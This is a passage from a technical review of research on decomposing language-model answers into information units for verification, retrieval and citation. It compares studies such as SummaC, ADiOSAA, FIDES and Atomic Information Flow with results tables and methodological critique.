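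Splitting reduces the number of source sentences needed to support a unit, but not to one. The argument for splitting relies on the evidence for each unit being in one place, which isn't true if, for example, a source names a person in one sentence and describes what "she" did in the next. Instead of splitting, a system can keep the answer sentence whole and search for a combination of source sentences that supports it.

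### A verifier can overlook one wrong detail in a long text

Many verifiers began as models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The training data for this task usually pairs single sentences, so it contains few long texts. A verifier trained on it may accept a long text just because most of it matches the source.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the article doesn't support. When the verifier processed the whole article and summary together, it assigned a probability of 0.91 that the article supported the summary. When it compared each article sentence with each summary sentence, the last summary sentence never scored above 0.04.

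They then used six human-labeled datasets of news summaries to test different ways of dividing the texts. In the version shown here, each piece of the summary keeps its best score against any piece of the article, and the summary's score is the average of those scores. One verifier was trained on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and the other on MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset. The figures are balanced accuracy.

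| Article | Summary | MNLI verifier | MNLI and VitaminC verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Whole | By sentence | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| By sentence | Whole | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| By sentence | By sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Dividing only the summary, which is the closest equivalent to splitting an answer, added one point. The MNLI verifier improved by 14 points only when both texts were divided into sentences, like its training data. Dividing only the article did little, since a single article sentence rarely supports a whole summary. The other verifier did equally well with both texts whole and both divided, so better training data had removed almost all of the benefit. Newer verifiers, such as *MiniCheck*'s, can avoid the mismatch between input and training data in the same way. SummaC divides texts only into sentences, so it doesn't show that cutting a sentence into smaller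 units helps.

A verifier can miss a wrong detail even in a single sentence. *CREDENCE* gives two versions of a scientific claim about a gene variant, APOE4. In both, the variant increases two processes in neurons, but one version ends with "delaying" the degeneration of certain neurons and the other with "causing" it. The verifier accepted both versions when it checked them whole. After splitting, it accepted the two shared units and rejected the false one about degeneration. *CREDENCE* calls this kind of masking the dominant failure on its scientific test set, although only 12% of the claims there join distinct assertions with a conjunction. The argument assumes that the verifier can judge the detail correctly once it is isolated.

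### A unit can make a more precise search query

The system often has to find relevant passages before a verifier can check a claim against them. Many systems use dense retrieval, in which a model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system looks for passages whose embeddings are close to the query's. A sentence about several subjects gets one embedding that has to represent them all. A query about a bridge's designer, opening and length may therefore be moderately close to many passages about bridges, while a query about the designer alone could be very close to the one passage that names her.

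The best-known evidence for small units in search comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023). *Dense X Retrieval* split the source text rather than the queries, dividing English Wikipedia into 257 million propositions averaging 11 words. It compared these with ordinary sentences and with passages averaging 59 words. A passage's score was the score of its highest-scoring proposition or sentence. The table shows how often the top five passages contained the answer to a question, averaged over five sets of questions.

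| Search model | Trained on labelled question–passage pairs | Passages | Sentences | Propositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | no | 34.3% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Contriever | no | 43.0% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| DPR | yes | 57.3% | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| GTR | yes | 65.2% | 66.7% | 68.0% |

Propositions helped every model, but the two trained for this kind of search gained less than three points. Propositions helped most with questions about people and things that Wikipedia rarely mentions. These questions mostly ask for one fact, which suits an index of single facts.

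Later comparisons are less favourable to propositions. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of dividing documents with four embedding models. For finding relevant documents in a large collection, propositions had the lowest average score with every model, about a fifth below paragraphs. The likely cause is lost context, because much of the deficit disappeared when the model processed the surrounding document before producing the propositions' embeddings. For finding a passage within one book, which is closer to finding support for an answer in a document the user has supplied, propositions ranked between second and fourth of the six. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) compared eight methods of dividing documents and found that those requiring more computation rarely gave consistent gains. The best choice depended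 on the embedding model, the dataset and the size of the collection.

Splitting the query is a more direct test of the argument. In *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) used queries that list up to ten conditions, such as a light laptop with a certain memory, price and storage. They scored the top ten results with NDCG@10, which gives more credit when relevant documents rank higher. For queries with at least four conditions, splitting lowered the score of the initial search by 1.6 to 4.3 points, depending on the embedding model, but raised the score by 3.9 to 7.6 points when a second model reordered the 50 documents already found.

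Yin and colleagues attribute the loss to "semantic dilution". Many laptops have 16 GB of memory, so a query about memory alone retrieves many documents that fail the other conditions. In a preliminary test with one embedding model, the average score of the initial search fell from 72.7 to 58.7 with single-condition queries, but only to 71.6 with queries that had two or three conditions. In the reordering step, the candidates were already plausible, and separate conditions helped the model distinguish between them.

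For each of these queries, one document had to satisfy every condition, whereas the evidence for an answer may be spread over several passages. In that case, no passage matches the whole sentence, so splitting it loses less. The argument that splitting produces sharper queries therefore depends on the evidence being spread out and on each unit having enough detail to identify its subject. For example, "It opened in 1931" would be a worse query than the full bridge sentence because it doesn't name the bridge.

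### An answer may leave out the facts it depends on

Suppose a user asks where the designer of the Varrick Bridge was born, and the model replies "Bergen". One document says that Ada Lindqvist designed the bridge, and another says that she was born in Bergen. The answer depends on both documents but names neither Lindqvist nor the bridge. A search for "Bergen" could find the second document, or any other page about Bergen, but would find the first only by chance.

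Questions like this are called multi-hop questions, because answering them takes a chain of facts. If a model writes the chain out, each fact can have its own citation:

1. Ada Lindqvist designed the Varrick Bridge.
2. Ada Lindqvist was born in Bergen.

This goes beyond the usual splitting because the model has to reconstruct the first fact from the question and the sources. That fact doesn't follow from the answer, so it would fail the entailment test that Metropolitansky and Larson apply to units. Balasubramaniam and colleagues train models to write out an answer's units before citing sources, a method they call DecompTune.

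Work on checking numerical claims suggests that a claim's wording alone is a poor guide to the evidence. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) compares search queries written from a claim alone with queries written by a model that could also see a fact-checker's published justification. The informed queries found better evidence, which shows how much useful information the claim leaves out. A practical system can't use them, since the justification only exists once someone has checked the claim. The paper suggests alternating between searching and splitting, so that early results can inform later queries.

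All this assumes that the model reconstructs the right chain. If it supplies the wrong designer, it will search for the wrong person. It may also find a well-supported chain that differs from the one behind the original answer. That chain is enough for a reader who wants to confirm the birthplace, but it doesn't show how the answering model arrived at its answer.

### Are smaller units easier to judge?

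Two studies tested this with SNLI, a dataset in which people wrote short sentences about image captions. A sentence can follow from its caption, contradict it, or be neutral, meaning the caption doesn't settle whether the sentence is true. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split 1,000 of these sentences into 3,263 units. Six language models then judged the sentences whole and unit by unit.

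A model's verdict on a sentence should be consistent with its verdicts on the sentence's units. If a caption supports a sentence, it must also support every unit, and if it contradicts the sentence, it must contradict at least one unit. For a neutral sentence, at least one unit must be neutral and none may be contradicted. Srikanth and Rudinger counted how often each model's verdicts obeyed these rules. They also used similar rules to work out a sentence verdict from the unit verdicts, and compared its accuracy with that of the model's direct verdict on the sentence.

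| Model | Accuracy, whole sentence | Accuracy, from units | Verdicts consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

All six models did worse with units, by 2 to 9 points. Some units were odd statements that would rarely appear elsewhere. For example, the splitter produced "There is a method of cutting grass" from "Two men cut grass by hand". It also replaced specific words with general ones, such as "man" with "person", and sometimes lost the connection between a person in the sentence and the same person in the caption.

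The table doesn't prove that individual units are harder, because a single wrong unit can make the verdict on a whole sentence wrong. Another experiment in the same paper compares units and sentences more directly, on a related task. The model is given new information about a scene and decides whether it makes a statement more or less likely. For instance, if the people around a table turn out to be toddlers, they are probably not in a work meeting. Here the researchers labelled the units by hand. DeBERTa, a small model trained for the task, was right about 91.1% of whole statements and 87.4% of the units that the new information affected. On the most strongly affected units, its accuracy was 91.5%. Those units were therefore about as easy as whole statements, and the less affected ones were harder. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped much further, from 92.6% on whole statements to 77.2% on units,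 but it had an extra option, "no effect", when judging units.

In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) ran four small verifiers on 9,824 sentences, almost the entire SNLI test set. Unit-level checking was 0.61 to 0.79 percentage points less accurate than direct checking. But 89.2% of the sentences contained only one fact, so there was nothing to split. If the two methods did equally well on those, the gap on the remaining sentences would be about six or seven points.

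Huang's detailed results for one small model show larger gaps. The strict rule again requires every unit to pass. The alternative adds up the verifier's probabilities for each label across the units and picks the label with the highest total.

| Facts in the sentence | Sentences | Direct check | Units, strict rule | Units, summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 881 | 88.4% | 77.1% | 80.6% |
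| 3 | 149 | 89.3% | 77.9% | 82.6% |

With three facts, the strict rule recognized only 21% of the supported sentences, compared with 69% for the direct check. Summing the probabilities recovered part of the loss. Elsewhere the paper gives higher figures, 85.9% and 86.6%, for what appears to be the same model and method, but these are also below the direct check's.

Huang also trained verifiers on units, using a new dataset made by splitting SNLI's training sentences and adding other examples. When the units' probabilities were summed, this training raised the small model's accuracy on three-fact sentences from 76.5% to 86.6%, a gain of 15 sentences out of 149. The result fits with *SummaC*, where the verifier did best on texts of the length it was trained on. A small unit can be harder for a verifier trained mostly on full sentences.

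Both SNLI studies test splitting under conditions that give it little chance to help. The source is a single caption, so there is no need to search for evidence or combine it, and errors are harder to miss in a short sentence. The studies show that making a statement smaller doesn't by itself make it easier to judge, but they don't show whether splitting helps with long answers and long sources.

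### When the meaning is in the connection

All four reasons assume that a sentence keeps its meaning when its parts are separated. That assumption fails when the sentence is mainly about how the parts relate. For example, an answer might say that the Varrick Bridge closed for six weeks because its foundations were weak. A source could confirm both the closure and the weak foundations but attribute the closure to a storm. If the splitter produces one unit for each fact, both will pass and the false explanation will go unchecked.

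Adding an unjustified causal claim is a common way to mislead people with accurate facts. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026), which classifies errors in how people present data, finds that such claims are the most frequent error in its collection of misleading data stories. The collection doesn't include language models' answers, so the finding doesn't show how often models make such claims.

Contrasts have a similar problem. "Although the bridge was narrow, it carried heavy traffic" implies that narrow bridges usually carry less. Neither half implies this on its own, and there may be no source sentence that states it.

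Comparisons often need two pieces of evidence at once. To check that one bridge is longer than another, a verifier needs both lengths, and if the answer gives neither, the comparison can't be split into smaller statements. Some comparisons can be split, but one part makes sense only if the other is true. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) divides "San Jose is the biggest city in Texas" into whether San Jose is a city in Texas and, if so, whether it is the biggest.

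Conclusions that depend on several facts together can't be split into smaller units. If a chair is to the left of a table and the table is to the left of a lamp, then the chair is to the left of the lamp, but neither fact alone supports that conclusion. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a test of how models reason about space, separates such conclusions from claims that a single fact can settle. It checks them by removing each fact in turn to see whether the reasoning still holds. A citation to either fact would be relevant, but a verifier given only one of them should reject the conclusion.

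Some splitters try to preserve these connections. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* has the model list causes, time order, comparisons and other relations before it splits a sentence. *VeriFact* (2025) looks for missing relations after the units have been extracted. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example of a company that bought two startups "as part of its expansion into healthcare". One unit covers the purchases, and another says that they were part of the expansion. The second unit makes the connection checkable, but it is hardly simpler than the original sentence because it contains the purchases, the expansion and the link between them.

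## Does splitting an answer first find better citations?

When the evidence for an answer is spread across a source, searching separately for each unit should find more of it. Several systems split the answer before searching for supporting passages, unlike DecompTune, which does both together. Splitting usually helped these systems find more of the right passages. But it added little over a good search model working on whole sentences, and some of the gains came from other changes made at the same time.

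### How ADiOSAA finds evidence for a unit

Sancheti and colleagues built the system ADiOSAA (Answer Decomposition and Optimal Selection Answer Attribution). Using FActScore's instruction, ChatGPT splits each answer sentence into information units. A verifier then estimates the probability that one or more source sentences support a unit. The verifier is RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters), trained on DocNLI, a collection of paragraph-length text pairs. DocNLI suits the task because the verifier's input often includes several source sentences.

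To find the source sentences that best support a unit, a system could test every combination. But each sentence can be either in or out, so N sentences give 2^N combinations. With 150 sentences, that is about 10^45. ADiOSAA uses a greedy algorithm instead, which makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back:

1. Score every source sentence on its own as support for the unit, and keep the best one.
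2. Add each remaining sentence in turn to those already kept, and score each enlarged set.
3. If the best enlarged set scores more than 0.3 above the previous score, keep the new sentence and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

For the unit "The Varrick Bridge replaced a ferry," the second sentence of the invented source begins "It replaced a ferry" but doesn't name the bridge. Suppose the verifier gives this sentence alone a probability of 0.55. Adding the first sentence, which names the bridge, raises the score by 0.40 to 0.95, so the algorithm keeps both. Adding the sentence about the storm barely changes the score, so the search ends. With 150 source sentences, these three rounds take 150 + 149 + 148 = 447 calls to the verifier.

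The threshold of 0.3 keeps the lists short. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a unit whose first sentence scores 0.7 or more never gets a second, and no unit gets more than four. The algorithm therefore usually leaves out a sentence that repeats evidence already in the list, even if the human annotators marked both sentences as correct.

The greedy search can also go wrong at the first step. If two source sentences support a statement only in combination, neither may score well alone, and the algorithm may start with an irrelevant sentence. A whole answer sentence is more likely than a unit to need combined support, which is a reason to expect splitting to help even with greedy selection.

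### What splitting added to ADiOSAA

Sancheti and colleagues tested four versions of the system, with and without splitting and with and without greedy selection, on two datasets. Verifiability contains answers from search tools, and its test set has 136 questions, each with a document of about 130 sentences. Hagrid contains answers by GPT-3.5, with fewer than three source passages per question on average.

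They also tested three retrievers, which rank source sentences by relevance to a whole answer sentence. BM25 matches keywords, GTR compares embeddings, and MonoT5 reads the answer sentence and a source sentence together. The table shows each system's F1 with a limit of one, two or four citations per answer sentence.

| System | Verifiability, 1 | Verifiability, 2 | Verifiability, 4 | Hagrid, 1 | Hagrid, 2 | Hagrid, 4 |
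|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting and greedy selection | 0.459 | 0.487 | 0.499 | 0.768 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Greedy selection only | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.411 | 0.782 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Splitting only | 0.317 | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.752 |
| Neither | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| BM25 | 0.567 | 0.499 | 0.369 | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.760 |
| GTR | 0.550 | 0.483 | 0.371 | 0.804 | 0.790 | 0.759 |
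| MonoT5 | 0.593 | 0.522 | 0.389 | 0.864 | 0.811 | 0.762 |

With greedy selection, splitting the answer first raised F1 on Verifiability by 0.047 at one citation and by 0.088 at four. On Hagrid, it lowered F1 by 0.014 at one citation and raised it by 0.018 at four. The gain on Verifiability was about the same whether the system chose from all the source sentences or from 150 that a different retriever had selected.

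Splitting helps more when more citations are allowed, because each unit gets its own search. On Verifiability, recall with splitting rises from 0.428 with one citation to 0.604 with four. Without splitting, it rises only from 0.388 to 0.418, because the greedy search rarely keeps more than two source sentences for a whole answer sentence. When only one citation is allowed, splitting can only change which one comes first.

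On Hagrid, splitting helps more without greedy selection, with gains of 0.216 to 0.258, possibly because the verifier then sees only one source sentence at a time. On Verifiability, splitting adds more without greedy selection only at one citation (0.074 against 0.047). At two and four citations it adds less, because the longer lists contain many wrong sentences. Precision falls from 0.375 at one citation to 0.256 at four. Hagrid's documents are short, so there are fewer wrong passages to choose from.

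The results without greedy selection also have two oddities. First, the version with neither component scores the same at every citation cap, so it apparently never gave more than one citation. The measured gain from splitting at two and four citations therefore includes any gain from allowing longer lists. Second, the two unsplit versions should score nearly the same at one citation, because the greedy algorithm starts with the sentence that the verifier rates highest, which a plain ranking would also put first. Yet their scores on Hagrid are 0.782 and 0.494. Some other difference must explain much of that gap, perhaps a rule that withholds weak citations. The comparison with greedy selection in both versions is therefore more trustworthy.

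MonoT5 beats every version of ADiOSAA when the limit is one or two citations. With a limit of four, ADiOSAA leads on both datasets, mainly because it can return fewer than four. MonoT5 always returns all four, although an answer sentence in Verifiability has only 1.6 correct citations on average, so its precision falls to 0.284, compared with 0.476 for ADiOSAA. But MonoT5 can be set to return only one citation, and its score is then higher than ADiOSAA's best at any limit on both Verifiability (where MonoT5 scores 0.593) and Hagrid.

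Sancheti and colleagues infer from the retrievers' success that the answers in these datasets stay close to the wording of their sources. They removed answer sentences copied directly from the document, but a close paraphrase still shares many words with its source. They also found errors in the splitting. From a sentence about the founding of The Beer Store, ChatGPT produced a unit that placed the founding in Ontario, a detail that wasn't in the sentence. A search for that unit could add a citation for a claim that isn't in the answer.

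### Which parts of an answer need a citation?

MonoT5 received only whole sentences in that experiment, so the result doesn't show whether it would do better with units. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition* (Ramu, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) tests this and also examines which parts of an answer need a citation. FActScore's prompt splits every sentence, including greetings and offers of further help, and searching for a source for each resulting unit may return an irrelevant passage.

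Their alternative, coarse-grained decomposition, gives GPT-4 the question and the whole answer, with instructions to split the answer at conjunctions. Each unit should be a statement that is relevant to the question and makes sense with the question in mind. Together, the units should convey the same information as the answer without repeating each other. GPT-4 should also leave out facts that the answer repeats in its introduction or conclusion.

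Language models often struggle to follow instructions about what not to do. Ramu and colleagues therefore have the model list both good and bad units, and a program keeps only the good ones. For a question about where a music video was filmed, the prompt's example of a bad unit is "The song is 'For You'."

One answer in Verifiability responds to the search "paint cast iron". It starts with a question about whether the user wants information and a recommendation for a wikiHow article, then describes how to clean, prime and paint the metal, and ends with an offer of more help. FActScore's prompt produced 14 units, including "This is a question". The coarse prompt produced four, all about cleaning, priming or painting. When Ramu and colleagues left the question out of the coarse prompt, it also produced a unit about the wikiHow article.

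The name "coarse" is slightly misleading, since the prompt's example splits one sentence about the music video into five units, including one saying that Long Island is off the eastern coast of the United States. The method produces fewer units partly because it omits some information. It also uses a simple grammatical rule to leave plain sentences, such as "Alex is an engineer", unsplit. The rule saves a call to the model and applied to 22 of 184 sentences in Verifiability's development set.

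Three annotators compared the two kinds of splitting and preferred the coarse units in 80% of cases. This preference is weak evidence that coarse units lead to better citations, because the annotators used the same instructions that GPT-4 had received. Ramu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining cases to the annotators' confusion about which units were relevant to the question, so people can disagree about what needs a citation even when they have instructions.

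### Whole sentences, fine units and coarse units compared

Ramu and colleagues tested the same three retrievers as Sancheti and colleagues, along with four language models. The retrievers used each unit as a query. A merging step took the best source sentence for each unit, skipped any already on the list, and sorted the results by score. The language models received the 100 sentences that BM25 ranked highest and chose the ones that supported the answer.

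Besides Verifiability, the experiment used QASPER, which contains questions about research papers. Its answers are only 15 words long on average but have an average of 3.65 correct citations among more than 500 source sentences. The table shows F1 scores when the retrievers were limited to one citation per answer sentence.

| Search method | Verifiability, whole | Verifiability, fine | Verifiability, coarse | QASPER, whole | QASPER, fine | QASPER, coarse |
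|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| GTR | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| MonoT5 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

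For the retrievers, using coarse units instead of whole sentences made almost no difference. Scores rose by 0.01 to 0.02 on Verifiability and fell by 0.01 to 0.03 on QASPER. At four citations, they rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on Verifiability and changed by at most 0.01 on QASPER.

Fine units lowered scores with every retriever and more than halved BM25's score on Verifiability. Ramu and colleagues suggest that splitting an answer too finely dilutes its information. The merging step may have made the drop worse. BM25 adds up a score for each word in the query, so scores for long and short units aren't directly comparable, and sorting by them can put the wrong citation first.

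The language models gained more from coarse units, 0.03 to 0.04 on Verifiability and 0.10 to 0.12 on QASPER. Fine units also beat whole sentences on QASPER with all four language models, although Ramu and colleagues write that fine units do poorly in every setting. GPT-4's recall rose from 0.15 with whole sentences to 0.27 with fine units, while its precision hardly changed.

One QASPER answer lists about ten tasks on which a paper evaluated its method, and the evidence is scattered over seven source sentences. When GPT-4 was given the whole answer sentences, it cited three source sentences about the paper's results, none of them correct. Given coarse units, it cited seven sentences, six of which were among the seven that the annotators marked. The other cited sentence describes a task that the answer mentions, so it was arguably a good citation that the annotators missed.

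Part of this gain may come from the prompt, which limits the model to returning at most two sentences. If that limit applies to each search, splitting an answer also lets the system cite more of the source. Raising the limit for unsplit sentences would show how much of the gain depends on splitting.

Splitting mostly brought the language models up to the level of the retrievers. On QASPER, GPT-4 with coarse units has a precision of 0.22 and a recall of 0.32, while BM25 with whole sentences and up to four citations has 0.22 and 0.31. On Verifiability, GPT-4 with coarse units is about level with MonoT5 when MonoT5 uses whole sentences and gives four citations, and well below it when MonoT5 gives only one. These language models date from 2023, and newer ones may need less help picking out the right sentences.

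The gain on Verifiability also comes partly from citing less. Of the 573 sentences in its answers that need no citation, a system using fine units gave citations for 509, and one using coarse units for 473. Ramu and colleagues credit this difference for the retrievers' higher precision. However, the experiment doesn't include a baseline that discards the same sentences and searches with the rest whole, so it can't separate the benefit of splitting sentences from the benefit of leaving some out.

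The bad examples in the prompt mattered too. Without them, GPT-4 scored 0.39 on Verifiability, the same as with whole sentences, and 0.23 on QASPER, still well above the 0.16 for whole sentences.

Ramu and colleagues give direct evidence that units make sharper queries. For two correct source sentences in the QASPER example, MonoT5's relevance score rose when the query was a unit instead of the answer sentence, in one case from -0.032 to -0.013. But a higher score improves the citation only if the sentence also moves up the ranking, and a shorter query may raise the scores of wrong sentences too.

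### Better citations or a different answer?

Some systems change an answer when the evidence contradicts it, which makes their citation scores harder to interpret. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one called ARE. In the paper's example, a model answers that Tom Brady has won six Super Bowls. ARE isolates this as a unit, finds a source that gives the number as seven, corrects the answer and cites the source. The source supports the corrected answer, not the original one, so a score measured after editing reflects both the search and the correction.

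ARE splits answers with a small Llama 3 model trained on 7,138 examples. To make the examples, the researchers took facts from the database Wikidata and had a language model combine them into text, so they knew in advance the right way to split each text. ARE then searches for evidence for each unit, and a verifier decides whether the evidence supports the unit, calls for an edit, or is irrelevant. If it's irrelevant, ARE expands the unit and searches again. This continues until the verifier finds support or ARE reaches its limit on attempts.

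Yan and colleagues also argue mathematically that units make better queries than the questions about the answer that some earlier systems use. A fact that links two things, such as a bridge and its designer, takes at least two questions to cover, one about each, but only one unit. So there are at least twice as many possible questions as units. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the entropy, or uncertainty about which one a model will write, is at least log 2 higher for questions. Yan and colleagues link lower entropy to better retrieval.

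The equal likelihood is an assumption. The result is about how predictable the queries are, so it doesn't guarantee that a search engine will rank the right page higher. The argument also compares units with questions, so it doesn't show that searching with units works better than searching with the unsplit answer.

*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a later system, FIDES, with a baseline that searches with the whole answer. In FIDES, a model divides the answer into sentences, replaces pronouns with names, and then splits each sentence into units. FIDES searches the web with each unit, divides the top five pages into four-sentence extracts, and keeps the best extract. It then combines the evidence for all the units in a sentence, compares it with the answer, and edits the answer if they conflict.

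The scores come from an automatic verifier, not from a list of correct citations. Recall is the probability that the best piece of evidence for an answer sentence supports it, averaged over the sentences in the answer. Precision is the share of the evidence text that supports at least one answer sentence. The table shows recall for GPT-3.5's answers to 150 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Whole answer, before editing | FIDES, before editing | FIDES, after editing |
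|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.609 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Mintaka | 0.436 | 0.671 | 0.684 |
| Natural Questions | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| StrategyQA | 0.258 | 0.479 | 0.490 |
| HotpotQA | 0.305 | 0.608 | 0.617 |

FIDES leads by 0.19 to 0.30 before any editing, and editing changes its recall by less than 0.02. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from the search. Editing made more difference to RARR, an earlier method that searches with questions about the answer. Its score on HotpotQA rose from 0.384 to 0.519 after editing, so comparing only final scores would make its search look much better than it was.

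Recall rose by a similar amount when Gemini 1.0 wrote the answers, but precision was slightly lower than for whole-answer search on all six datasets tested with that model. Searching with a whole answer tends to find pages about its main subject. Most are relevant, but the search misses evidence for the details.

A single search for a whole answer is a weak baseline, though, because the system could search once per sentence instead. Yan and colleagues also tested per-sentence search. The table shows F1 after editing, again with GPT-3.5.

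| Dataset | Search by whole answer | Search by sentence | Search by unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.724 | 0.780 | 0.829 |
| Mintaka | 0.541 | 0.641 | 0.752 |
| Natural Questions | 0.530 | 0.620 | 0.714 |
| StrategyQA | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.527 |
| HotpotQA | 0.395 | 0.466 | 0.645 |

On the first three datasets, about half of the improvement over whole-answer search came from splitting the answer into sentences, and the rest came from using information units. Units added most on StrategyQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, which is expected if the evidence is spread over several pages.

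Searching by unit also means more searches, and FIDES keeps an extract from each, so a sentence with three units can collect three extracts while the sentence baseline gets one. More evidence can only raise this measure of recall. But precision also rose, by 0.04 to 0.20, so the extra extracts weren't mostly irrelevant. A fairer test would give the sentence baseline its three best extracts.

Dividing the answer into sentences before splitting it also mattered. When Yan and colleagues split the whole answer directly into units, F1 fell below that of the sentence search on every dataset except HotpotQA. They attribute this to unresolved pronouns and to the loss of the sentence structure that FIDES uses to combine evidence. Pronouns can't be the whole explanation, since removing only the instruction to replace them lowered recall by less than 0.02.

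The researchers also compared their automatic scores with human judgements on 50 answers from each of three datasets. The correlation was 0.81 to 0.90 for precision but only 0.54 to 0.75 for recall, where FIDES gained most. In a stricter test that counted only fully supported answers, 20% of HotpotQA answers passed with FIDES, compared with 6% with whole-answer search.

### Splitting the sources as well

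*Atomic Information Flow* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits both the answer and its source documents into units. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, lists the facts in each document, then matches every unit of the answer to all the facts that support it. The system cites the documents those facts came from. For instance, if an answer says that one director was born later than another, the system can match the comparison to both birth dates and cite both pages. The system doesn't edit the answer, so the scores measure only citation.

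The baseline uses a single prompt to have GPT-5 nano write an answer and cite its sources at the same time. The table compares the methods' F1 on questions the answering model got right.

| Dataset | Answer and citations in one pass | Splitting and matching |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| MS MARCO | 49.1% | 54.2% |
| MuSiQue | 70.9% | 76.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 84.5% | 78.4% |

The split version was better on two datasets, level on one and worse on another. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its precision fell from 91.9% to 80.1%. One possible cause is the matching prompt's instruction to find every fact that supports any part of a unit, including all the facts used in a chain of reasoning. This may add documents that aren't marked as necessary in the dataset.

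The split version also did better on incorrect answers in all four datasets. Those scores are harder to interpret because the scoring counts only documents that support the *right* answer as correct citations. A model that took a wrong answer from an irrelevant document should cite that document, but would lose points for doing so.

Gao and colleagues checked 50 HotpotQA examples by hand and agreed with 94% of the splits and 92% of the matches, so errors in these steps probably don't explain the mixed results. The comparison is less informative about splitting because the two systems cite sources for different answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the split version's answers, while the baseline wrote its own. The split version also chose its citations after the answer was complete. Isolating the effect of splitting would require having GPT-5 nano find citations for GPT-4.1's answers without splitting them.

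## What if the model splits and cites in one pass?

In ADiOSAA and the coarse splitting of Ramu and colleagues, the splitter doesn't receive the source as input, so it can't base the size of the units on which facts share a source sentence. A model that can read a long document could instead split and cite in one pass, writing each unit next to the source sentence that supports it. Balasubramanian and colleagues test this approach, treating attribution as a reasoning problem in which the units are intermediate steps between the answer and its citations.

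### From an answer to units and citations

In one of their examples, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the answer is "Yes, both were American". The model first writes two units, that Derrickson is American and that Wood was American. For each unit, it then copies the source sentence that gives the director's nationality. The answer names neither man, so the model has to take the names from the question.

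Sometimes the missing detail is only in the source. In the prompt's example, the question is who wrote the famous 1925 novel narrated by Nick Carraway, and the answer is F. Scott Fitzgerald. One source sentence identifies Fitzgerald as the author of *The Great Gatsby*, and another identifies Carraway as its narrator. The title links the two sentences but appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the model should add it to the units.

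Each unit has to match a single source sentence, so the source determines how finely the model splits its answer. If one sentence gave both the opening year and the length of the Varrick Bridge, one unit would cover both facts.

The instructions also tell the model to leave out units that the source doesn't support. For the bridge sentence, the model should list the opening and the length but not the designer. The method therefore finds evidence for supported units but doesn't flag unsupported ones, so a reader wouldn't learn from the output that the designer's name lacks support.

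### GPT-4.1 mini with and without splitting

Balasubramanian and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, without further training. In one prompt, they asked the model to cite sources for the answer directly, and in another, to split the answer into units and cite a source for each. They had the model reason step by step in both cases, so the benefit of reasoning in general isn't counted as a benefit of splitting.

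| Dataset | F1, direct | F1, with splitting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.696 | 0.802 | +0.106 |
| HotpotQA | 0.608 | 0.751 | +0.143 |
| QASPER | 0.491 | 0.478 | −0.013 |
| Verifiability | 0.272 | 0.402 | +0.130 |

In relative terms, F1 rose by 15% on MuSiQue, 24% on HotpotQA and 48% on Verifiability, and fell by 3% on QASPER. The gains of 13% and 12% given in the paper's text don't match these scores.

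The gains on MuSiQue and HotpotQA fit the argument for writing out a chain of facts, since both datasets contain multi-hop questions. The result on QASPER is more surprising. Splitting helped language models on QASPER in Ramu and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt allowed at most two source sentences, but it doesn't help in this experiment, where the direct prompt has no such limit. This suggests that splitting had helped partly by letting the models cite more sentences, although the two studies also used different models.

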